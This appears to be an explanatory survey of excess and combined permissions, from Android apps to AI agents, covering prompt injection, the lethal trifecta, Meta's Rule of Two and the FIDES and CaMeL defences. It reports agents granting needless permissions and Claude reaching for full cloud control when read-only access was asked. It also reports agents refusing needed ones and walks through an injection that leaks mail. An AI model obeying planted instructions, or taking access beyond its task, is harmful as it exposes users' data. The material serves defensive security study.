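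Android 6 removed much of the reason to request permissions early, since apps could now ask when they needed one. But it also gave apps another way to accumulate permissions, because an update could automatically gain any permission in a group the user had already allowed. In *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by modifying an app that reminds people of their friends' birthdays. The original needed access to contacts. Their version also requested the list of accounts on the phone, such as Facebook and Google, and sent it to a server. The accounts permission was in the contacts group, so a user who had allowed contacts would have received the update automatically and probably noticed nothing.

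The researchers then compared the permissions in almost 2.9 million successive releases of real apps. About 17% of the apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, had at some point requested a dangerous permission that Android would grant in this way. In AndroZoo, a much larger research collection, the share was about 7%. Both figures assume that users had granted the earlier permission. The apps' code used at least 56% of these automatic grants.

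Some of the uses look like plain abuse. A keyboard app with more than 100 million installations already had permission to read the phone's state, and an update added access to the call log, which was in the same permission group until Android 9. The new version could send the user's call history to the company's servers, although the part of the app that did this was hard to reach. A children's quiz about good manners released a version that could list accounts, and two days later it gained access to contacts and uploaded the whole address book. The researchers picked out the most suspicious apps, so these cases don't show how common such abuse is.

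### Why a standing grant exceeds each task

Agents have a further source of excess that careful developers can't remove. Suppose a user gives an agent three jobs, which need the sets of permissions *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃. If the user grants permissions once, in advance, the agent has to hold everything in any of the three sets. During the first job, it then has an excess of

(*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ *N*₃) − *N*₁

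which is everything that only the other two jobs need. A radio app does much the same job every day, so this excess is small. A general-purpose agent might summarize a document in the morning and reorganize a database in the afternoon, and its standing permissions have to cover both.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured excess in this task-by-task sense. They studied *skills*, packages of written instructions, often with code, that an agent uses for a particular kind of work. One real skill tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, its instructions also direct the agent to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the computer and its recent commands. If another user wanted the report sent, sending it would be part of the job.

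To decide what a task needs, Wu and colleagues had a language model write requests that each skill could plausibly receive. They ran the skill on each request with and without the suspect action, and a model judged whether the user still got what they asked for. An action counted as excessive if the task succeeded without it or if the request didn't authorize it. They found at least one such action in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%, and a manual check of a sample confirmed about 94% of the positive results. This counts only excessive actions that skills take, so the share of agents holding permissions they don't need for the current task must be far higher.

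### Servers and skills

The MCP servers that give agents their tools have no equivalent of Android's central permission system. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that each server's developer writes the permission checks. Some servers have none, and many check once and then reuse the result.

The best measurement of excess permission in these servers comes from *MAP*, in which Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that let agents use databases. They sorted database operations into three levels: reading, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables. For each server, they compared the level of access specified in its setup instructions with the highest level its code appeared to use. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly called for complete control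 of the database, although 31 of those servers only read and added data. One server's instructions recommended an all-powerful account to read three tables of background information.

This rate is much higher than Stowaway's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Ma and colleagues studied setup instructions, and a careful user may have ignored them and created a more limited account. Their method also leaves out queries configured only when the server runs. But their three levels are very coarse. A server that needs one table and can read the entire database counts as having no excess permission, for the same reason that Stowaway would pass the radio app.

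Convenience is part of the cause. Giving every server its own limited account requires the people who run the server to coordinate with the people who run the database. Many servers instead use whatever login already exists, and several may share one. The database then can't distinguish a reporting tool from a maintenance tool, so both get the same permissions.

Servers also tend to offer more tools than one user needs. GitHub's official server has over 90, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and most agent software gives users no easy way to select a safe subset. If the server's operator adds a tool for deleting code repositories, nearly all agent software makes it available without asking the user. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats, describes a related problem in which servers request more access for new features and keep it after those features are removed,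 but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

Permission requests mean something different in skills than in Android apps. The standard format lets an author list tools in the skill's header, but the list only approves those tools in advance. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without a prompt and every other tool remains available. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than their contents could do.

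This is the reverse of what Felt and colleagues found on Android, and Pandey and colleagues have a convincing explanation. An Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, so cautious developers requested too many. A skill can use any permission the agent already has, so it still works if its author doesn't declare the permissions it uses. Even so, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted 94 skills that requested far more than their stated purpose required. It gives the hypothetical example of a code-tidying tool that asks to read and write every file on the computer.

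Since skills inherit the agent's permissions, their excess depends mostly on what the user has allowed the agent to do.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Users of coding agents often grant broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as "allow everything that starts with python", which are nearly as broad.

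The second kind of rule is broader than it looks, because a command that starts with "python" can run any program written in the Python programming language. A user who wants the agent to run one test script may write a rule that also lets it run a program that deletes or uploads the user's files. The radio app had the same problem, but here the user chose the category. Claude Code accepts narrower rules, but a user who writes a separate rule for each script will keep getting permission prompts for new scripts.

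It isn't clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half of those users had done so, or 24% of all active users. Either way, it was common, and Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

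Users also grant broad permissions without writing rules. In the same figures, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users probably did this to avoid interruptions, since they approved 97% of prompts anyway. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing prompts with automatic review, so it had reason to stress how badly the old system worked. But the numbers come from its records of what people did, which are better evidence than a survey. Anthropic now suspends the broadest allow-rules while automatic review is on.

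### Agents that press "Allow"

An agent operating a phone may also have to answer permission requests itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how well agents do this. In one example, a user asks the agent to set an alarm, and the clock app requests the microphone so that the user can stop alarms by voice. Setting the alarm doesn't require the microphone, but if the agent presses "Allow", the app keeps the access until someone withdraws it.

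The researchers tested four models on 67 tasks in five Android apps. At the third step of each task, they inserted a permission request made to look like Android's own. Some requests were for something the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. Others were for a minor convenience, for something that had little to do with the task, or for very sensitive access. Three outside experts checked the labels and largely agreed on which requests an agent should allow.

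The researchers also tried two additions to the agents' instructions. One was a short reminder to ask whether the task required the permission. The other was a four-step check that ended with denying anything not strictly necessary. In each cell below, the first number is the share of unneeded permissions that the agent granted, and the second is the share of needed ones that it didn't grant:

| Model | Original instructions | Short reminder | Four-step check |
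|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% / 0% | 22.7% / 6.0% | 0% / 68.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% / 4.5% | 18.2% / 7.4% | 1.5% / 47.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% / 25.8% | 15.7% / 31.8% | 0.5% / 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% / 32.4% | 2.6% / 65.1% | 0% / 83.8% |

The miss rate is the share of unneeded permissions a model granted, and the false-block rate is the share of needed permissions it refused, so a lower sum is better. With the original instructions, GPT-5 granted the fewest unneeded permissions but refused a third of the needed ones. The short reminder made Gemini and Qwen much better at distinguishing needed permissions from unneeded ones, and their sums fell from 69% to 29% and from 61% to 26%. It mostly made GPT-5 refuse more, and its sum rose from 58% to 68%. The four-step check almost eliminated unneeded grants, but all four models then refused about half or more of the permissions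 they needed.

The agents' decisions also depended on which app they were using, which should have mattered less. In one test, the calendar app asked for contacts in order to share playlists, which makes little sense. GPT-5 refused all 12 of these requests when it was playing music, but granted 7 of 14 identical ones when it was working in the calendar. The other three models also granted a larger share when working in the calendar. Agents apparently treat a request from the app in use as reasonable, whatever its stated purpose.

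The experiments don't establish that agents grant permissions in order to finish their tasks, although the title suggests it. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned completing the task, but the researchers rightly didn't treat this as proof of what caused the decision. They also used artificial requests in only five apps, and newer models may do better.

Agents can also choose excessive access without any prompt. Anthropic describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account, and the automatic reviewer stopped it. *FORTIS* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of choice, where an agent can often meet a request with either a narrow tool or a broader one.

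### From excess to damage

An unused permission does no harm until a developer decides to use it, an attacker takes over the program, or an agent makes a mistake. If the chance of such an event is *q*, and the excess permission would add damage *E* when it happens, the expected added damage is about *qE*. Both numbers vary widely. The most common unnecessary permission that Stowaway found only let apps check the state of the network connection. Some of the over-privileged apps requested permissions that Android reserves for the phone's manufacturer, and Android ignored those requests.

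Ma and colleagues gave an agent's database server an administrator's account, although the server only needed to read data for writing reports. When they fed the agent hostile text, its software chose an administrative command, and the database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database would have refused the same command from a read-only account.

Most software that can do dangerous things isn't designed to harm anyone. Pandey and colleagues judged that 70% of the skills they studied could do at least one sensitive thing, such as running shell commands or reading files, while about 5% showed signs of malicious intent. Removing every skill with such abilities from a marketplace would mostly remove legitimate ones, many of which need those abilities to be useful.

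Programs with no excess permissions can also do harm. Vidas and colleagues cite a study of 30 popular Android apps that found between half and two thirds did something questionable, such as reporting the user's location to other companies. The apps were using permissions they had requested, so checking for unused permissions wouldn't have revealed the problem.

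## How do harmless phone permissions combine into harm?

An app that can use both the microphone and the internet can upload recordings of its user's conversations, which neither permission allows alone. In this simplest form of compositional harm, one app has both permissions. Permissions can also combine across apps, and an app can sometimes get protected data without the permission for it.

### Forbidden combinations

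*On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, an early security tool meant to catch dangerous combinations of permissions within one app. When an app was being installed, Kirin compared its permissions with nine rules and rejected the app if it broke any of them. One rule was that no app could have all three of the permissions to read the phone's state, record audio and use the internet. A music player might need the phone's state so that it can pause during calls, a dictation app needs the microphone, and many apps need the internet. An app with all three permissions could detect the start of a call, record it and upload the recording.

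A rule like this names a forbidden set of permissions, *R*. Kirin rejects an app with permissions *P* if

*R* ⊆ *P*

which means that the app has every permission in the forbidden set. The check is very fast and nobody has to read the app's code, but it can only establish what the app would be able to do.

The researchers ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in Android's market, and over 95% passed. Five of the apps that broke a rule did things the researchers considered so dangerous that people should install them only with extreme caution. Another five had dangerous permissions, but their descriptions suggested a reasonable need for them. So about half of Kirin's alarms were false. The test can't show how much malware Kirin would miss, because the most popular apps probably included little of it.

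Someone also has to think of each dangerous combination in advance. Android already had 103 permissions in April 2009, which could form 5,253 different pairs and 176,851 sets of three.

### Drawing over the screen and pressing buttons

*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that security experts had underestimated what two phone permissions could do together. The first lets an app draw on top of other apps, and music players and Facebook Messenger use it for small floating windows. The second, the accessibility permission, lets an app read the screen and press buttons so that it can help people with disabilities.

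The permissions to draw over the screen and to press buttons were each already known to be risky, but an attack that used only one was hard to hide. An app that can only draw over the screen can show the user something false, but it can't detect when or how the user reacts, so it can't keep the false picture up to date. An app that can only press buttons can change the phone's settings, but the user will see it happening. An app with both permissions can cover the screen with a picture of something else while it presses the buttons underneath, so the user doesn't see the changes being made.

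To find out whether people would notice, the researchers asked 20 participants to try what looked like a short tutorial. The app could already draw over the screen, as an app installed from Google's store could. Participants tapped three buttons, which actually switched on the accessibility permission. They then watched a video for about 20 seconds while the app installed a second app with every permission enabled. In another task, participants logged in to Facebook with a test account while the app stole the password.

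Each participant did every task twice, once with the attack and once without, in random order. Nobody suspected an attack, including two people who noticed glitches on the Facebook screen caused by bugs in the prototype. Even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and let participants explore the phone, no one could work out what the app had done.

The participants were told that the study was about whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects, so they had a reason to look for anything odd. This makes it more convincing that none of them noticed. But with only 20 people, a count of zero is still compatible with as many as 14% of users noticing.

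The permission to draw over the screen also helped the app get the accessibility permission. Android made users switch on the accessibility permission by hand and showed them a warning, but an app that can draw over the screen can disguise what the user is agreeing to. Google's store granted the drawing permission without asking the user. Only two participants knew what the drawing permission allowed, five knew what the accessibility permission allowed, and nobody knew both.

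The researchers demonstrated the combined attack but don't report finding it in real apps, although criminals had abused each permission separately. They also showed that the store would have been a weak barrier. Within a few hours, it approved a test app that requested both permissions and could download and run new code.

Google acknowledged the problems, but most were still unfixed when the paper came out, months after the researchers reported them. Fixing them meant changing core parts of Android. Google could have stopped granting the drawing permission automatically, but the researchers understood that it didn't want to interrupt users of popular apps such as Facebook and Uber with another prompt. They proposed letting developers mark buttons and screens as sensitive, so that Android could restrict what other apps did to them. Android 12 later added a more limited protection that lets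 an app hide other apps' overlays while its own screen is showing.

### Apps that lend out their permissions

Android apps can ask each other to do part of a job. But an app that has a permission may use it to carry out a request from an app that doesn't. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) named this problem and looked for it in the apps that came with Android 2.2.

In one of their examples, the phone's own Settings app had permission to switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on and off, and it did so at the request of any app, including apps with no permissions. Any app could also make the clock sound an alarm with no end time, which continued until the user shut the clock down. Rules like Kirin's would not help here, because the app making the request may have no permissions, and the app carrying it out has only the permissions it should have.

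To estimate how many apps might have this weakness, the researchers examined 872 and found that 320 (37%) had sensitive permissions and accepted requests from other apps. Those apps were possible targets, but this didn't prove that anyone could misuse them. The researchers built working attacks only against preinstalled apps, and found 15 vulnerabilities in five of the 16 they examined. Their tool probably missed others. Google confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

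Phone manufacturers introduced more weaknesses by adding their own apps. In *Detecting Capability Leaks in Android-based Smartphones*, Grace, Zhou and colleagues (2011) tested eight phones for 13 powerful permissions and found that preinstalled apps exposed 11 of them to apps that had not been granted them. On HTC phones, an app with no permissions could record audio or send text messages to premium-rate numbers by having a preinstalled app do it. On a Samsung phone, such an app could erase all the user's data. One HTC phone exposed eight permissions, while Google's two phones exposed only one each, which let an app do no more than remove a particular language installer.

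This evidence is stronger than a laboratory demonstration because the weaknesses were on phones that people had bought, but it doesn't establish that anybody exploited them. Motorola and Google confirmed the problems on their phones, but HTC and Samsung were slow to respond. The US Federal Trade Commission later brought a case against HTC, alleging that it had let developers collect information without going through Android's system for getting users' permission.

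Felt and colleagues also proposed a general defense. When one app acts on a request from another, the operating system would temporarily allow it only the permissions that both of them have:

*P*(acting app) ∩ *P*(requesting app)

In a longer chain of requests, every app would need the permission. The defense stopped all the attacks the researchers had found. But an app might need a new permission just to keep using a harmless service from another app, which would give it more access than before.

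### Apps that cooperate

Two apps can also divide a forbidden combination between them on purpose. *Soundcomber* (Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated a way around the kind of rule that Kirin applied. Its app looked like a voice dialer or memo recorder, so its request for the microphone seemed reasonable, and it didn't ask for internet access. When the user phoned a credit card company, the app recorded the call, recognized the company's automated menu and extracted the card number the user spoke or typed. It did this on the phone, so it only had to pass on 16 digits, rather than recordings of about 100 kilobytes a minute.

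A second app, with internet access but no microphone access, then sent the digits to a server. Together the two apps had the forbidden pair of permissions, though neither had both. Blocking ordinary messages between the apps wouldn't have been enough, because they could signal to each other through shared features of the phone such as its vibration settings. The recording app could also send the card number without a second app, by having the phone's browser open a web address that contained it. This used the internet access that the browser needed for its normal work.

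The researchers' defense blocked recording during calls to numbers on a list, such as those of card companies. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012) described a more general defense that checked the whole chain of requests between apps. It also controlled their use of files and local network connections, which apps could otherwise use to avoid the check.

*Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large-scale search for such cooperation, covering 100,206 popular apps from Google's store and 9,944 known malicious ones. These make about six billion possible pairs, too many to analyze one by one, so the researchers analyzed each app once, recording what sensitive data it might send to other apps and what it would do with data it received. They then matched senders with receivers.

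More than 99% of the connections between apps carried no sensitive data. But one of the researchers' categories still contained 1,785,102 connections that could give the receiving app data it had no permission to access. All of these came from only 62 sending apps, an average of nearly 29,000 connections each.

That pattern looks more like carelessness than collusion. Most of the risky messages described a type of task without naming a recipient, so thousands of apps could have been eligible to receive them. The researchers found no collusion through messages addressed to a particular app, the obvious way for two colluding apps to communicate. But they couldn't determine intent from the code alone, and in some cases both apps came from the same developer. The total also counts connections that were possible in principle, including between apps that may never have been on the same phone.

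### Getting the data without the permission

Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, found apps that were definitely cooperating, and others that got protected data on their own. They ran 88,113 popular Android apps on modified phones, with software tapping the screen at random for ten minutes, and recorded everything the apps sent over the internet. They then looked for location data and identifying numbers sent by apps that didn't have permission to access them. For each case, they reverse-engineered the app's code to see how it got the data, then searched the other apps for the same code.

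| Protected data | Indirect source | Apps observed using it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's unique ID | A file that another app had saved in shared storage | 13 | 159 |
| The ID of the phone's network hardware | System functions that didn't check permissions | 42 | 12,408 |
| The ID of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal location | Network records open to every app, or the router itself | 5 | 355 |
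| Exact location | Details stored in the user's photos | 1 | 1 |

The last column greatly overstates the problem, because many of these apps already had permission to access the data. Of the 12,408 apps that contained code from Unity, a popular system for building games, all but 748 had the relevant permission.

The first row is a real case in which apps shared a permission through code libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads. A library can use any permission the user has granted to the app that contains it. When an app had permission to read the phone's ID, the library saved the ID in a file, where copies of the library in other apps could read it. Hong Kong Disneyland's app sent the ID to Baidu in this way. Taylor (2017) had warned that a library present in several apps could pool all their permissions, even though the user had never granted the whole set to any one app.

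These libraries needed only an ordinary shared file, not vibration signals like Soundcomber's. They used it to get a phone's permanent ID rather than card numbers. Companies can use that ID to keep tracking the phone after its owner has reset its advertising ID.

Reardon and colleagues observed at most 61 apps using any of these methods, fewer than one in a thousand. But rare methods can affect many people if popular apps use them. Twenty apps with Baidu's code had no permission to read the phone's ID and could get it only from the shared file. Together, these apps had at least 700 million installations. The researchers' count is a minimum, because their random tapping couldn't get past login screens and they didn't look for leaked contacts or text messages.

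Some of the apps' developers may not have meant to evade Android's permissions. The photo service Shutterfly read the locations stored in users' pictures and sent them to its server, but the researchers point out that the company may not have wanted the locations. It's harder to find an innocent explanation for OpenX, an advertising company whose code first requested the router's ID from Android and used the indirect source only if that request was denied.

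Android had already tried to close one of these routes. Versions 7 and 8 began requiring location permission for scanning nearby Wi-Fi networks and for reading the ID of the connected router, but apps could still read the ID from the unprotected network records. After Reardon and colleagues reported their findings, Google paid them a reward and announced that Android 10 would fix many of the problems. The fixes reached only people whose phones could run the new version. When the researchers began collecting data, most users still had Android 6 or older.

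### Honest apps with the same permissions

Rules against combinations of permissions would also block many legitimate apps, which need the same combinations as malicious ones. Fratantonio and colleagues examined 4,455 popular apps and found 24 that used the accessibility permission, most of them security tools such as password managers and antivirus apps. Seventeen of the 24 could also draw over the screen. A rule against combining the two permissions would have rejected all 17, including several with more than 100 million users.

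A password manager has to recognize a login form in another app and fill it in. Software that steals passwords needs much the same abilities. The two differ in what they do with the password afterward, and Android has no permission that covers this.

Narrowing a rule reduces false alarms but makes the rule easier to evade. A rule against having both microphone and internet permissions would reject every app for making voice calls online. Adding a third permission to the rule, as Kirin did with permission to read the phone's state, lets some harmless apps through, but an attacker may be able to do without it. Soundcomber, for instance, didn't request permission to see which number the user was calling and instead identified the company from the recorded greeting.

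Rules about pairs of apps would be even worse if they considered only permissions. Nearly every phone has one app that can use the microphone and another that can use the internet, so a rule against that pair would flag nearly every phone. PermissionWatcher flagged almost that many with rules about single apps.

Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore added information about whether the apps could communicate. They use rules to find groups of apps in which one can read protected data, another can send data out, and the two can pass the data between them. They treat a match as a reason to run a slower analysis that traces where the data goes, not as proof that the apps are colluding.

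## How do permitted agent actions combine into harm?

People want AI agents mostly for combining tools, so a rule that treats combinations as suspicious will flag nearly every useful agent. Even an agent whose developer built it in good faith can become harmful after reading text that misdirects it.

### One request and three permissions

Suppose a user asks her agent to find her train's arrival time in her mail, check the railway's web page for delays, and send her sister a message saying when to come to the station. The agent needs permission to read mail, read web pages and send messages. She would probably grant each one without much thought, and each is fairly safe on its own. An agent that can only read mail has no obvious way to pass it on. One that can only read web pages may read a hostile page, but it has nothing worth stealing. One that can only send messages has only the information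 she gives it.

Now suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the web page, telling the agent to send the user's mail to a stranger. The harm takes four steps:

1. The agent reads the mail, and its text becomes part of what the model works from.
2. The agent reads the web page, which adds the attacker's instruction to the same text.
3. The model takes the instruction for part of its task and produces a tool call that sends the mail to the stranger.
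4. The gate looks up the rule for "send messages", finds that the user has allowed it, and lets the call through.

The order of the actions matters as well as the set of permissions. If the agent reads the mail, reads the page and sends a message once each, there are six possible orders. Only the two that end with sending can leak the mail to the attacker, because the agent has to read the mail before the message can contain it, and read the page before the attacker can influence the message.

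Sending the message before reading the page would be a protection in a program with fixed steps, but an agent can send a second message after reading it. For the gate to make use of order, it has to track what the agent has read and apply stricter rules to what it sends afterwards. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defense against such attacks, argues more generally that the order, the inputs and the user's authorization determine whether legitimate operations add up to a harmful one.

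### Too many sequences to review

Nobody could review every combination of permitted actions in advance. Ten permission categories form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets, which a patient team could review, but these sets leave out the order in which the agent acts. The 120 sets of three categories alone give 720 sequences, and a 20-step task with ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences.

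Kirin could check a phone app before it ran, but an agent has no finished sequence of actions to check in advance because its model selects them as it runs. An attacker can change that sequence by putting text where the agent will read it.

A single permission category can also serve more than one purpose in an attack. Mail contains private data, but it can also carry the attacker's instruction, since anyone can email the user. Opening a web page also sends out the page's address, which can contain stolen text. (Soundcomber used a phone's browser this way.) An agent that can read mail and web pages can therefore leak the mail without permission to send messages, and one that can read mail and send messages can leak it without opening a web page. Of the three pairs of permissions in the example, only web pages and messages together leave the mail safe.

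### Rules about three properties

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) proposes checking whether an agent's tools together give it access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending private data out, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

This is the same kind of rule as Kirin's, but with a single forbidden set. It also covers cases where one tool has all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read strangers' public comments, read private code and publish changes, so an attacker could use it to expose the private code. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025), Willison also relays a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor that a poisoned web page could make Google's programming tool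 Antigravity collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

Both cases came from security researchers, so they show that real products had the weakness but not that criminals were using it. Willison lists more than a dozen other products with the same problem. Most of the vendors fixed it promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Those fixes don't help people who combine tools from different vendors themselves, as MCP encourages, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

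Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) extends the idea beyond stolen data. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

The user with the train to catch could satisfy this rule in several ways. She could restrict the agent to mail and web pages from sources she trusts, which removes A. She could paste in the arrival time herself and keep the agent out of her mail, which removes B. She could also limit C by letting the agent message only people she has chosen, or by approving each message before it is sent. In that case she would also have to limit which web addresses it can open, and Meta suggests a similar control for a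 travel assistant. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Like Kirin, both rules raise false alarms. If every email and web page the agent reads on a particular day comes from an honest source, prompt injection can't cause harm that day, but the agent still has all three properties, so Meta's rule still requires supervision. A company could avoid this by admitting only material from known authors, which Meta suggests for an agent that writes code on internal systems. The agent then lacks property A, and the rule no longer requires supervision. But someone has to decide which authors to trust, and much of a mail assistant's value comes from dealing with people the user doesn't know yet.

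The rules also miss harm that involves no attacker. In the folder-tidying test by Qu and colleagues, agents deleted the only copy of some passwords. The agents had access to sensitive data and could change it, but they read nothing hostile, so they had only two of the three properties and the Rule of Two permits that. The lethal trifecta doesn't apply either, since nothing left the computer. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and describes it as a supplement to older security principles.

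Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, welcomed Meta's version because it covers changes as well as theft, but he soon objected that Meta's diagram labeled each pair of properties "safe". An agent that combines untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change things can do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change things only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

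The reply saves the rule, but it makes property B depend on which systems count as sensitive, which is a judgment about consequences. Two developers could classify the same agent differently. One might think a public discussion forum isn't a sensitive system, while another might think it is because of what an agent could post there under the user's name.

### Following the data

*Information-flow control* labels each piece of data by source or secrecy and restricts where the labeled data may go. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s. Two systems from 2025, Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, apply it to agents. Information-flow control addresses combinations of actions directly, because the labels record what an agent has already read.

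Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced FIDES. It gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent produces something new from data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and

readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. In the train example, the labels would be:

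| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The railway's email | No | The user and the railway |
| The railway's web page | No | Anyone |
| A message based on the email and the page | No | The user and the railway |

A gate can then check these labels before each tool call. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out two rules that they consider enough for most practical cases. An action with consequences may go ahead if the model had read nothing untrusted before deciding on it. An action that sends data out may also go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

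These rules stop an ordinary agent from carrying out the attack, but they also stop it from doing its task. The model has read an email and a web page, so its context is untrusted, and neither the stranger nor the sister is allowed to read the email. The gate therefore blocks the messages to both of them. The labels do take account of order, because the gate would have allowed a message to the sister before the agent opened the email, but the agent wouldn't yet have known when the train arrived.

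FIDES avoids this false block by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes decisions. When the agent fetches the email and the web page, FIDES stores each text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model then calls a second, "quarantined" model to write a message from the two variables. The quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything. FIDES stores the message in a third variable, which the planning model sends to the sister. Because the planning model has read only the user's request, its decision to send is trusted and the gate lets the message through.

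The attacker can still influence the message's content. The hidden text might cause the quarantined model to write the wrong time, and the sister would receive it. Costa and colleagues give the similar example of an email that produces an empty summary, and note that a stricter rule could require the content itself to be trusted. That rule would also block every legitimate message based on the user's mail.

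Some tasks require the planning model to know what the untrusted text contains. If the user wants a message sent only when the train is late, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no. A rule can let the planning model see that answer, since a yes or no can hardly carry an instruction. But if the user asks the agent to do whatever the railway's email requires, the planning model has to read the email. The model's context then becomes untrusted, and the gate blocks most of what it might do next.

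### A plan written in advance

CaMeL also has a planning model and a quarantined one. But its planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. For the train example, the program might look like this:

```
mail = search_mail("train")
page = read_page(railway_site)
text = quarantined_model("Say when to come", mail, page)
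send_message(sister, text)
```

The fourth line already names the recipient when the hidden instruction arrives in the second line. The instruction can affect the text but can't add a fifth line. If the program contains a conditional step, such as sending a message only when the train is late, untrusted data can determine which branch runs but can't create a new one.

A fixed plan isn't enough if an important input comes from untrusted data. Suppose the user asks the agent to send her ticket to the address in the railway's email. An attacker who can change that address can redirect the ticket without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and its rules can block the agent from sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

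These rules check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket an agent opens to be closed eventually, which no check on a single call can guarantee. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps, searches the map for paths that break a rule, and returns any it finds to the planning model so the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT can't determine how often a loop will repeat, so it allows for any number of repetitions and may reject some safe plans.

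Neither FIDES nor CaMeL prevents every leak. FIDES controls where data goes directly, but someone watching the agent's actions may be able to infer a little from which ones it chooses. For example, if the agent sends a message only when the train is late, anyone who sees the message can infer that the train is late, whatever its text. *LLMbda*, another 2026 paper, found that CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value labeled as trusted even when the value depends on an untrusted condition.

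When every source is trusted and correctly labeled, flow control improves on the trifecta and the Rule of Two by letting the agent use all its tools without supervision, since nothing it reads makes its context untrusted. But it is no better at preventing honest mistakes. If a user asks an agent to tidy her own folder and it deletes the wrong file, it has acted on trusted data in a trusted context, so both of the rules that Kolluri and colleagues describe would allow the deletion. They point out that flow control can't guarantee safety when a model misinterprets a request, so it can replace human approval only as a defense against attacks.

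### The cost in completed tasks

Both systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When they switched off FIDES's rule checks, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could open the hidden variables and then continue as usual.

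The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with flow checks | FIDES with flow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Adding checks cut the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it only to 50%. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment, and the labels can't distinguish that from an attack. Travel was the exception because most of its tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text only made the work harder. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, helped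 FIDES complete 68% of the travel tasks.

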